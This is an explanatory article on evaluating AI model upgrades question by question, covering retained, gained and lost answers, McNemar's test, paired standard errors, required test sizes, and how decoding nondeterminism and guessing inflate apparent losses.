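# Comparing two AI models question by question: retained, gained and lost answers as evidence of a real improvement

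## What does a question-by-question comparison measure?

A question-by-question comparison of two AI models records, for each question on a test, whether the old model solved it and whether the new model did. The more common method compares only total scores. The same three-point gain in total score can occur because the new model solves everything the old one solved and a few more questions, or because it solves many new questions but fails nearly as many that the old one solved.

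### Benchmarks, graders and repeated attempts

The test is normally a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces benchmarks back to standardized tests of computing power. AI benchmarks mostly consist of curated questions that represent some capability, such as reasoning, tool use or knowledge of a field. A "question" may be a multiple-choice item in law, a competition problem in mathematics, or a bug in a program that the model has to fix.

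A grader decides whether an answer counts as right. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists three kinds in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: ordinary code, another language model, and human judges. Code costs little to run and gives the same result every time. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults reported in Python projects, the grader runs the project's own tests, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared successive GPT models from OpenAI. For knowledge and mathematics questions, they used a program that extracts the answer from the reply's last line and checks it against the reference. They counted replies in an unreadable format as wrong, even when the answer was correct, because software that depends on the model could not have used them either.

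Accuracy is the share of questions that the grader marks correct, so 300 out of 500 is 60%. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Each question therefore has its own solve rate, the share of repeated attempts that the model gets right. Xu and Wu estimated this rate from 50 attempts by each model at each question.

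A single upgrade can greatly raise the solve rate on some questions and lower it on others. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) reports that the mean solve rate on a 26-question physics test about graphs of motion was 43% for GPT-4 and 84% for its successor GPT-5. The solve rate rose from 1.6% to 100% on one question but fell from 81.6% to 40% on another, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answer options.

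An average also combines two kinds of variation, between questions and within a single question. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%: word problems about small data tables, and judgments on whether a logical argument is valid. The models' results on any one table problem were fairly consistent, and most of the variation was between problems. Their results varied more on any one logic question.

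For some purposes one success in several tries is enough. The measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. With solve rate p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a solve rate of 5% fails a question nineteen times in twenty, yet it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. In practice nobody knows p exactly. Chen and colleagues, who introduced pass@k in their 2021 paper on the code-writing model Codex, estimated it by drawing n attempts, at least as many as k, and counting the c correct ones. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives their formula:

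pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a made-up example to show the difference between ability and reliability. A model tries ten tasks four times each. In a simple setting, it solves nine of them every time and the tenth never. In a harder setting, it might solve six every time and four never, which would mean it had lost the ability to do three tasks. Or it might still solve the same nine on some attempts but none of them on all four, which would mean it could still do all nine tasks but none of them reliably.

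### The two-by-two table

Once each model has a right or wrong result on each question, every question falls into one of four cells.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | retained (R) | lost (L) |
| Old model wrong | gained (G) | both wrong (W) |

Lost and gained questions have several names in the literature. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) called them "negative flips" and "positive flips". Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) call them "forgetting" and "backward transfer" in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Software engineers call a loss a regression.

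With N = R + L + G + W questions in all, three quantities summarize the table:

- retention = R / (R + L), the share of the old model's solved questions that the new model also solves
- net gain = G − L
- turnover = G + L

The old model solves R + L questions and the new one R + G. The difference in accuracy is therefore

(R + G)/N − (R + L)/N = (G − L)/N

Subtracting the old model's accuracy from the new model's cancels the retained questions, and the questions both models fail count toward neither score. The difference is the net gain, gained minus lost, as a share of the test. If ten questions move from "retained" to "lost" and ten from "both wrong" to "gained", the net gain stays the same but turnover rises by twenty, so the score difference cannot reveal turnover. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, use the same identity and point out that the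 two accuracies alone are not enough to calculate retention. The identity also holds when a single model answers two wordings of the same question, as in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026).

In practice, gains and losses sometimes cancel almost perfectly. Cho and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net gain of 0.05 percentage points. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) describes a coding model that solved 52 of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With extra instructions about testing and keeping edits small, the same model again solved 52. It solved only 37 tasks in both runs, so it gained 15 and lost 15, though some of these changes are surely due to luck.

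The table requires a yes or no for every question, so when a model attempts each question several times, researchers have to choose how many successes count as solving it. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed models through training and counted a question as mastered only if every attempt succeeded. By that rule, a question that slips from 16 successes in 16 attempts to 12 is no longer mastered, while a rule of "more than half" would count it as retained. Neither rule is wrong, but two studies that use different rules will report different retention for the same pair of models.

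### One score difference, three cases

Take a benchmark of 500 questions. The old model solves 300 of them (60%) and the new one 315 (63%). Here are three tables that fit those totals:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 300 | 280 | 250 |
| Gained | 15 | 35 | 65 |
| Lost | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 185 | 165 | 135 |
| Net gain | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Turnover | 15 | 55 | 115 |
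| Retention | 100% | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Case C is far from the limit. The totals would also permit 200 gained questions and 185 lost ones, with a retention of 38%.

The 20 questions lost in case B are 4% of the benchmark but 6.7% of the questions the old model answered correctly. The second figure is the relevant one for people who already use the old model, and a comparison should state its denominator.

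The three cases differ considerably for those users. Xu and Wu describe companies that build software on a commercial model and must move to its successor when the vendor retires it. If the benchmark resembles their work, case A means that everything that worked on the old model still works. In case B one working task in fifteen breaks, and in case C one in six, and somebody has to find and repair each one. A customer who never used the old model has nothing to break, so they can reasonably look at the 63% alone. Developers often test progress and retention separately. Anthropic's guide recommends one set of tasks that the system still mostly fails, to measure progress, and another that it passes nearly every time. The second set in effect tests retention, because a drop in its score signals that something has broken.

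A researcher reads the cases differently. In case A, the update looks like an addition, and the obvious next step is to see what the 15 gained questions have in common. Case C looks more like an exchange. Its net gain of 15 is small compared with the 115 answers that changed, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than the same net gain in case A. The researcher would want to know whether the 50 losses cluster in one subject or answer format.

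A table like case C could also come from a new model that is no worse than the old one on any question. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Beyond the Mean* that a two-point gain is compatible with a slight rise on every question, a large rise on a few questions, or a mixture of rises and falls. A slight rise on every question can still produce lost questions when each model gets only one attempt, because a model with a 60% chance of solving a question has a 40% chance of failing it.

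### Why a gain does not make up for a loss

Subtracting losses from gains treats questions as interchangeable, which Harmon and colleagues argue is wrong for knowledge. A model that has learned one US president and forgotten another does not have the same knowledge as before, and remembering a rule of the numerical library NumPy does not help a programmer who needs the syntax of a particular cloud service. Yan and colleagues give a user's example, in which a new version of photo software mislabels old pictures that the previous version labeled correctly. Each new mistake feels like a step backward to the user, even if the average number of errors has fallen.

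Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. Cacioli compared two pairs of small open models on questions from four subjects. Llama 3.1 scored higher overall than Llama 3 but did worse in physics, and Qwen 3 scored higher overall than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law. A lawyer who chose between the two Qwen models by overall score would have picked the one that did worse on the law questions.

The difference between two models' average scores is the right summary when the questions are random draws from one uniform task, such as telling whether a picture shows a cat, because nobody cares about any particular picture. Most language model benchmarks instead combine many subjects and skills into one score. The more varied the questions, the less a single user can learn from the net gain.

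### Three meanings of a "true capability gain"

Suppose the result is case A, with 15 questions gained and none lost. Someone who calls this a true gain in capability may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the gain is not due to luck, meaning that the new model has higher solve rates on these questions and would come out ahead again if both models retook the test. Evidence for this comes from repeated attempts and from a paired significance test, which uses both models' results on each question.

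A broader claim is that the gain holds on new questions of the same kind. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, it found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can also make the two measures differ. A model that has memorized the 15 answers will solve those questions on every attempt, so repeating the test will not reveal the memorization. Detecting it requires questions that the model cannot have seen.

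The most ambitious claim is that the new model has an ability the old one lacked. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, how likely a model is to be right in one attempt, from capability, whether a right answer is within its reach. It sets the practical threshold for "within reach" at a solve rate somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. Suppose the old model had a 30% solve rate on one of the gained questions but happened to fail when tested. Its chance of solving that question at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) is 97%. If the new model solves it 95% of the time, the improvement is real and may well carry over to similar questions, but the old model could already solve it. Harmon and colleagues likewise caution that newly correct answers often come from drawing out knowledge the model already had. To support the claim of a new ability, a researcher has to give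 the old model many attempts at the questions it failed.

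## Why does the same gain count for more when few questions are lost?

All three cases in the running example have a net gain of 15 questions out of 500, but that gain could happen by chance more easily in some cases than in others. In case A, all 15 changed answers would have to favor the new model by chance. In case C, the 115 changed answers would only have to split 65 to 50, and splits that uneven are common.

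### Disagreements as coin tosses

If the two models are equally good, they will still disagree on some questions, but each disagreement is as likely to favor the old model as the new one. Questions on which the models agree cancel out of the score difference, so they give no information about which model is better. The amount of evidence therefore depends on the number of disagreements, which can be far smaller than the number of questions.

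Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. In its exact form, the test gives the probability that G + L fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed gains and losses. This probability is the p-value. When gains outnumber losses,

p = 2 × [C(G + L, 0) + C(G + L, 1) + … + C(G + L, L)] / 2^(G + L)

The factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the old model's favor. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small invented example in which a repair method fixes eight of 20 problems, breaks one and leaves the other 11 unchanged. Treated as coin tosses, the nine changed results can fall in 512 equally likely ways. Ten of those contain at most one loss and ten contain at most one gain, so p = 20/512, or 0.039.

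In case A of the running example, all 15 tosses favor the new model, so p = 2/2^15, or about 0.00006. In case B, with 35 questions gained and 20 lost, p is 0.058, and in case C, with 65 gained and 50 lost, p is 0.19. By the usual convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05, so only case A is significant, though case B is close. A test that ignores the pairing and treats 300 out of 500 and 315 out of 500 as results on two separate sets of questions gives p = 0.33 in all three cases.

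A simpler approximation makes the role of the losses visible. Each toss moves the net gain up or down by one, and after n fair tosses it typically lies about √n away from zero. McNemar's original statistic divides the observed net gain by this typical distance:

z = (G − L) / √(G + L)

Turnover equals the net gain plus twice the losses, because every lost question needs an extra gained question to make up for it. So z can also be written as

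z = net gain / √(net gain + 2 × losses)

When the net gain is fixed, z depends only on the number of losses. Each extra loss must be matched by an extra gain, so it adds two coin tosses. The typical distance is 3.9 questions in case A, 7.4 in case B and 10.7 in case C, so a net gain of 15 is 3.9 times that distance in A, 2.0 times in B and 1.4 times in C.

Real models show the same pattern, and sometimes the smaller gain has the stronger evidence against luck. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared neighboring models in the top ten of a public leaderboard on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The model calme-3.2-78b beat its close relative calme-3.1-78b by 1.2 points, with 253 questions gained and 111 lost. Reflection-70B beat Arcee-Blitz by 1.9 points, with 1,680 gained and 1,454 lost. Both p-values are tiny, at about 7 in 100 trillion for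 the first pair and about 6 in 100,000 for the second.

The exact test and the approximation can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that involves choosing the most likely continuation of a text, Kotawala found that Gemma-7B solved 295 questions that Llama-3-8B failed, while Llama-3-8B solved 249 that Gemma-7B failed. The approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. In case B, they give 0.043 and 0.058.

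Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test would report a difference where none exists, across 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rates. At the 5% level, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. The approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but was never higher than 5.4%. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its rate never exceeded 5% in their calculations, and it gives a p-value of about 0.044 for case B. P-values of 0.049 and 0.054 are still not meaningfully different amounts of evidence, and an analyst should choose the version before seeing the result.

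Even with no losses, a gain cannot be significant at the 0.05 level unless the models disagree on at least six questions. Five gains and no losses give an exact p-value of 0.0625.

### The margin of error

A p-value measures how surprising the gain would be if only luck were involved. To estimate how large the true gain could plausibly be, we also need the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one.

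Score each question +1 if the new model gained it, −1 if it lost it and 0 if the two models agreed. The average of these scores is the accuracy difference, (G − L)/N. The average of their squares is (G + L)/N, because gains and losses both count as 1 when squared. The variance is the second figure minus the square of the first. Dividing it by N and taking the square root gives

standard error = √(G + L − (G − L)²/N) / N

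In case A the standard error is √(15 − 0.45)/500, or 0.76 percentage points. The true difference lies within about two standard errors of the measured one in 95% of repetitions, which gives the ranges in this table.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Pairing ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gained / lost | 15 / 0 | 35 / 20 | 65 / 50 | not used |
| Exact p-value | 0.00006 | 0.058 | 0.19 | 0.33 (approximate) |
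| Standard error (points) | 0.76 | 1.48 | 2.14 | 3.08 |
| 95% range for the gain (points) | 1.5 to 4.5 | 0.1 to 5.9 | −1.2 to 7.2 | −3.0 to 9.0 |
| Correlation between the models | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.52 | treated as 0 |

The range for case B just excludes zero although its exact p is above 0.05, again because the range rests on an approximation.

The last row comes from an equivalent formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the paired standard error in terms of each model's own standard error and the correlation between their results:

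standard error = √(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × SE_old × SE_new × correlation)

The correlation is high when the models succeed and fail on the same questions. If it is zero, the last term disappears, leaving the formula for two unrelated samples. Ignoring the pairing therefore amounts to assuming a correlation of zero. For two models with accuracies of 60% and 63%, that would mean about 237 disagreements in 500 questions, but the data contain 15, 55 or 115. Miller points out that even unrelated models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so pairing improves precision without requiring more questions. An analyst without the question-by-question results can still use the second formula if the developers publish the correlation along with the scores.

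Lower solve-rate noise would shrink the standard error further, and repeated attempts at each question are one way to get it.

### How many questions does a comparison need?

The same quantities show how large a test must be. To be significant at the 5% level, a gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, half of all repetitions would fall short of the threshold. For an 80% chance of success, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Write g for the true gain and d for the share of questions on which the models disagree, both as fractions of the test. Setting g equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of questions gives

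N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Detecting a three-point gain requires about 250 questions at case A's rate of disagreement, 950 at case B's and 2,000 at case C's. If each model answered different questions, it would require about 4,100 per model. A 500-question benchmark is large enough for case A but too small for cases B and C.

With d fixed, halving the gain makes the necessary test four times as large. But if the new model loses nothing, the disagreements are the gains themselves, so d equals g and the formula reduces to 7.85 × (1 − g)/g. Halving the gain then only about doubles the requirement. A one-point gain without losses takes roughly 780 questions to detect, while a one-point gain between models that disagree on 10% of questions takes roughly 7,800. (The first figure is rough, since it implies only about eight disagreements.)

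Kotawala applied this kind of calculation to five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, 40 comparisons in all. Pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. The factor is roughly 1/(1 − correlation), so the typical pair had a correlation just over 0.5, close to case C. Models would have to be much more alike to give savings as large as case A's.

Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved, meaning the benchmark had too few questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. These were all seven gaps of two points or less and four of the ten between two and five points. Every larger gap was resolved. This standard is stricter than statistical significance. The HellaSwag gap between Gemma and Llama was significant (p = 0.049) on 10,042 questions, but an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small would require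 about 20,000.

A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions it needs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates that showing a compressed copy of a model is within two points of the original would take 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 749 on GPQA, which is harder. The original and the copy typically disagreed on 14% of the MMLU questions but only about 5% of the GPQA questions. Across 1,707 comparisons, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 4.2, and by between 2.3 and 14.7 on individual benchmarks. These savings are larger than Kotawala's, as expected for a model and its own compressed copy.

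On a small test, the gaps among leading systems can be too small to detect even when those systems rarely disagree. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, has a split of 322 items on which the five best fine-tuned systems disagree 3.6% of the time on average. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, but the smallest gap that the split can dependably detect at a stricter significance level of 1% is 3.6 points.

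A favorable ratio of gains to losses can also come from too few disagreements to trust. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) tested two changes to a system that answers questions about long videos. Choosing the video frames differently gained 22 questions out of 200 and lost 15, a rise of 3.5 points. Adding text from the soundtrack gained 10 and lost 4, a rise of 3.0 points. The second rise is smaller but better supported (p = 0.18 against 0.32), although neither is significant. On the full set of 900 questions, the rises shrank to 1.2 points for the frame change and 0.4 for the soundtrack text. The change that had seemed better supported ended up with the smaller gain, and this kind of reversal should be expected with only 14 disagreements.

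### What a significant gain leaves open

McNemar's test concerns only the net change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which uses a one-sided version to detect damage to optimized models, states that accuracy falls if and only if losses make up more than half of the disagreements. A model can therefore lose many questions and still pass any test of its accuracy, provided it gains enough others. On the 500-question benchmark, 100 gained and 50 lost questions would give about the same p-value as case A's 15 and 0. The net gain would be ten points instead of three, but the new model would fail a sixth of the questions the old model solved.

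Fewer losses strengthen the case for a net gain of a given size, but a large enough gain is strong evidence even with many losses. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, calme-2.4-rys-78b solved 1,871 questions that Reflection-70B failed, and failed 1,076 that Reflection-70B solved. It scored 6.6 points higher overall, with a p-value below one in a quadrillion. Yet somebody who switched to it from Reflection-70B would lose correct answers to about 14% of the questions that Reflection-70B had solved.

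Seeing no losses on the test also doesn't prove that the new model never loses anything. Suppose the new model fails a share r of all questions of this kind that the old model solves. The chance of seeing no losses among 300 such questions is (1 − r)^300. At r = 1% that is 4.9%, so case A rules out loss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of solved questions. If a company relies on the old model for 10,000 similar tasks and switches to the new one, nearly 100 of them could still break. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 solved questions with no losses.

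Losing one question instead of none makes almost no practical difference. If the new model had gained 16 questions and lost one, the net gain would still be 15, the p-value would be 0.0003, and the upper bound on the loss rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.6%.

Significance does not make a gain important, either. The exact p-value depends only on the disagreements, so 15 gained questions and no losses give p = 0.00006 whether the benchmark has 500 questions or 50,000, though the gain is three points in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Closely related models are the most likely to produce significant but tiny gains, because they disagree so little. Two of the models on Kotawala's list differed on only 52 of 12,032 questions, 32 in favor of one and 20 in favor of the other. That gap of 0.1 points is not significant (p = 0.13). With 12 gains and no losses, the gap would have been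 the same size, but p would have been 0.0005.

The opposite mistake is to read a high p-value as proof that two models are equal. Case C is compatible with anything from a one-point loss to a seven-point gain. Singh's remedy is to choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and to claim equivalence only if the data show that the difference lies within it. Case C would fail both this test and the test for a gain, so it is inconclusive.

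The calculations also assume that the disagreements are separate tosses, which is not true when questions are related. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, a model that misunderstands one passage may fail several questions at once. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error of a model's DROP score. If all 15 gained questions in case A concerned the same passage, they would be closer to one toss than to 15.

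Grouping questions by subject matters even for the 6.6-point gap between calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B, which comes largely from particular subjects. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, the number of questions needed to resolve the gap rose from about 430 to about 13,600, more than the benchmark contains. The higher-scoring model is clearly better on this mix of subjects, but it is much less certain that it would be better on a different mix.

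The coin-toss argument applies beyond the test only if the test's questions resemble a random draw from a larger pool, an assumption Miller makes explicit. Even a very low p-value cannot rule out contamination.

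## How many questions change hands when the model has not changed?

In case B, the new model fails 20 questions that the old one solved. Some or all of those losses may be luck, because a model that picks its words partly at random also fails some questions it solved on an earlier run. The no-change baseline is the number of gains and losses that appear when an unchanged model answers the same questions twice. McNemar's test does not provide this baseline because it compares gains with losses, which are about equal for an unchanged model whether there are five of each or fifty.

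### Deriving the baseline

Suppose the same model attempts a question twice, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the question's solve rate. If the attempts are independent, the four cells of the table have these probabilities:

| | Second run right | Second run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First run right | p² | p(1 − p) |
| First run wrong | p(1 − p) | (1 − p)² |

The question counts as lost with probability p(1 − p) and as gained with the same probability. Adding up over all questions gives

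expected losses = expected gains = sum of p(1 − p)

expected retention ≈ sum of p² / sum of p

The second line is approximate because it divides one expected value by another, but the error is negligible on a test of several hundred questions.

The product p(1 − p) is largest at a solve rate p of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. False losses therefore come mostly from questions that the model solves only some of the time.

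Suppose the old model in the running example always solves 250 of the 500 questions, solves 100 of them half the time and never solves the other 150. Its average score is 300, or 60%. Each of the 100 questions it solves half the time has a one-in-four chance of being solved in one run and missed in the next, which counts as a loss. The unchanged model thus loses about 25 questions, gains about 25 and retains about 275 out of 300, or 91.7%. In Case B, the new model lost only 20 questions and retained 93.3%, so it lost fewer than the old model would be expected to lose between two of its own runs.

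An improvement on the toss-ups alone would produce a table much like case B. Suppose the new model solves the toss-ups 65% of the time and otherwise matches the old one. We would then expect 100 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5 losses and 100 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 32.5 gains.

| | Unchanged model (expected) | Toss-ups raised to 65% (expected) | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 275 | 282.5 | 280 |
| Gained | 25 | 32.5 | 35 |
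| Lost | 25 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 175 | 167.5 | 165 |
| Net gain | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Retention | 91.7% | 94.2% | 93.3% |

The baseline shows how many losses luck alone could produce, but subtracting it from the observed losses doesn't give the number of real losses. In the middle column, subtraction would give 17.5 − 25, or −7.5, because raising the solve rate of a toss-up makes a false loss less likely. Subtraction can also miss real losses. If a new model always solves the toss-ups but can no longer solve 25 of the questions the old model always solved, subtraction gives zero even though all 25 losses are real. Identifying the real losses requires testing each question separately.

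Case A could not occur with this old model. To lose none of the toss-ups, the new model would have to solve nearly all 100 of them, and it would then gain about 50 questions instead of 15. A gain with no losses is likely only if the old model's results barely vary from run to run. Case C has 50 losses, twice the baseline, and luck would not explain this because the number of losses between two runs of the unchanged model typically varies by only about four.

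But that conclusion depends on the number of toss-ups, which can't be determined from the score. A model that always solves 200 questions, solves another 200 half the time and never solves the remaining 100 also scores 60%. If it were run twice, the second run would lose about 50 of the questions solved in the first, for a retention of 83.3%, the same as in case C. At the extremes, a model that gives the same answers every time loses none, and a model with a 60% solve rate on every question loses about 120. In general, if a is the average accuracy and v is the variance of the solve rates across questions, the retention of an unchanged model is about a + v/a, which can lie anywhere between the model's accuracy and 100%.

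The baseline therefore has to come from data. The simplest method is to run the old model twice and count. With n attempts at each question, c of them right, the best estimate of p(1 − p) for that question is

c(n − c) / (n(n − 1))

Using the observed rate c/n for p in p(1 − p) underestimates the baseline on average, by half with two attempts and by a tenth with ten.

### A frozen model that seemed to change

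Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured such a baseline in *Phantom Gains*, a study of self-training, in which a model learns from its own solutions. They trained several versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the correct answer. Another learned from solutions whose answer matched the majority of its eight attempts, whether or not the majority was right. For comparison, a third learned from a much larger model's correct solutions.

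Before training and after each round, every version attempted each test question 128 times with some randomness and once at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding, so in theory it should give the same answer every time. A frozen copy of the untrained model went through the same evaluation. Because this copy had not changed, any gain or loss it showed had to be measurement error.

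With one temperature-zero answer per question, the frozen model appeared to lose nine and gain six of 200 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The untrained model solves about 170 of the 200 more often than not, so losing nine means retaining roughly 95%. If a trained model had produced the same numbers, a researcher could have reported that training removed three abilities for every two it added.

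The 128 other attempts show that the 15 changed verdicts had little to do with ability. The frozen model solved one of the "lost" questions 89.8% of the time in both evaluations. On one of the "gained" questions, its measured solve rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

The baseline was much higher on a second test, built from 1,163 problems that the model had solved in between a quarter and three quarters of eight attempts. There the frozen model lost 120 questions and gained 100. It solved about 711 of the 1,163 more often than not, so its retention was around 83%, close to that of case C. This test deliberately contains many near-toss-ups, and an ordinary benchmark would have fewer, but the result shows that a baseline measured on one benchmark cannot be used for another.

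Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the single answer with a rule based on all 128 attempts. After the first evaluation, a question becomes solved when its solve rate reaches 59% and unsolved when it falls below 41%. Between those thresholds, it keeps its previous status, so small fluctuations around 50% don't count as changes. Under this rule, the frozen model lost one MATH-500 question and gained none. On the 1,163 problems, it lost five and gained four.

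Even this small baseline grows with the number of evaluations. The trained models were evaluated four times, once before training and once after each round. When the researchers also evaluated the frozen model four times, it typically lost eight of the 1,163 problems and gained ten. The two self-trained versions lost 88 and 106, far more than chance would explain. A single measurement of the baseline can also mislead. In three runs of the same temperature-zero comparison on MATH-500, 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5% of verdicts changed.

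For the rule based on 128 attempts, the researchers could almost have calculated the baseline instead of measuring it. Treating attempts as independent draws, they predicted four losses and three gains between two evaluations on the 1,163 problems, and the typical measured result was three losses and four gains. For single temperature-zero answers, the same kind of calculation predicts no changes at all, because it treats those answers as fixed. (It also gave too low a baseline for their count of questions newly within a model's reach.)

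### Why temperature-zero answers vary

To find out why the verdicts had changed, Xu and colleagues reran the 200 MATH-500 questions on the frozen model at temperature zero, twice with 64 requests in progress at once and twice with one request at a time. Between the two passes, 16 verdicts changed with 64 simultaneous requests, but only four changed with single requests.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the number of simultaneous requests matters because it can change the order in which the model's numbers are added. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order affects the result. In the post's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

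A language model computes many long sums for every word. To keep the processor busy, the software may split each sum into parts, and the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests it is handling together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model at the time, so the same question can produce slightly different scores for the candidate words.

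Thinking Machines Lab points out that multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time. This counts against the popular explanation that the variation arises because the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a program for running language models on servers, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the variation.

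Differences this small matter only when two candidates are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, make 32,640 predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). They ran each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The top candidate changed in 62 predictions (0.19%), all among the 4.3% in which the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

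One different token can change the rest of an answer. At a rate of 0.19% per token, an answer of about 365 tokens would have an even chance of at least one change if each token carried that risk independently. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the generated solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions before they tried to reduce the problem by training. Most of these differences presumably do not change the final answer, since far fewer verdicts changed in the MATH-500 test. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation is smaller for shorter answers and for models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Models that reason at length before answering should be among the most affected.

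The technical setup also affects the baseline. In a comparison of number formats, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed predictions with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 with the more precise float16, and none with 32-bit numbers. For one model, batch size made a difference for texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 and 16, but not in batches of 32. It made no difference for texts of 512 tokens, so testing only the longer texts would have missed the effect. A baseline is therefore valid only for a comparison that uses the same hardware, number format and request pattern.

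Xu and colleagues sent requests to a hosted service one at a time, but some variation remained. They suspect that the service was still batching their requests with those of other customers, or that something else they couldn't control varied.

Software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size removes this source of variation, though it can halve the speed. An unchanged model would then gain and lose no answers, but zero would be a poor baseline for a trained model, because a tiny change in the weights can tip near-ties just as rounding does. Some questions would still switch between right and wrong without any meaningful change in ability, so repeated attempts remain necessary.

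### Correcting for guesses

Multiple-choice questions add another source of luck, because a model that does not know the answer may still pick it. Harmon and colleagues note that if two models guess at random on yes/no questions, the first will be right and the second wrong on 25% of all questions. This is p(1 − p) at p = 0.5. They propose a correction for guessing that needs no repeated attempts, only each model's accuracy and the number of answer options, k.

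The correction rests on two assumptions. The model either knows the answer or guesses with equal probability among all the options, and the old model's guesses are independent of the new model's. Under the first assumption, there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so

share of lucky answers = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

A model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions gets 30% wrong. It must therefore have guessed another 10% correctly, which leaves 60% that it knew. A question counts as lost by chance if the old model guessed it correctly and the new model gets it wrong:

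chance losses = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

chance gains = (1 − old accuracy) × (1 − new accuracy) / (k − 1)

The two amounts are equal. Harmon and colleagues subtract them from the observed shares of lost and gained questions, and replace any negative result with zero.

The paper illustrates the formula with a model that falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, with 10% of the questions lost. The old model's lucky share is 0.2/3, or 6.7%, and the new model gets 30% wrong, so the formula subtracts 0.067 × 0.3, or 2 percentage points, leaving 8%. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives "about 6%", which would mean subtracting about 4 points. That figure appears to be an arithmetic slip, so the formula is the better guide for applying the method.

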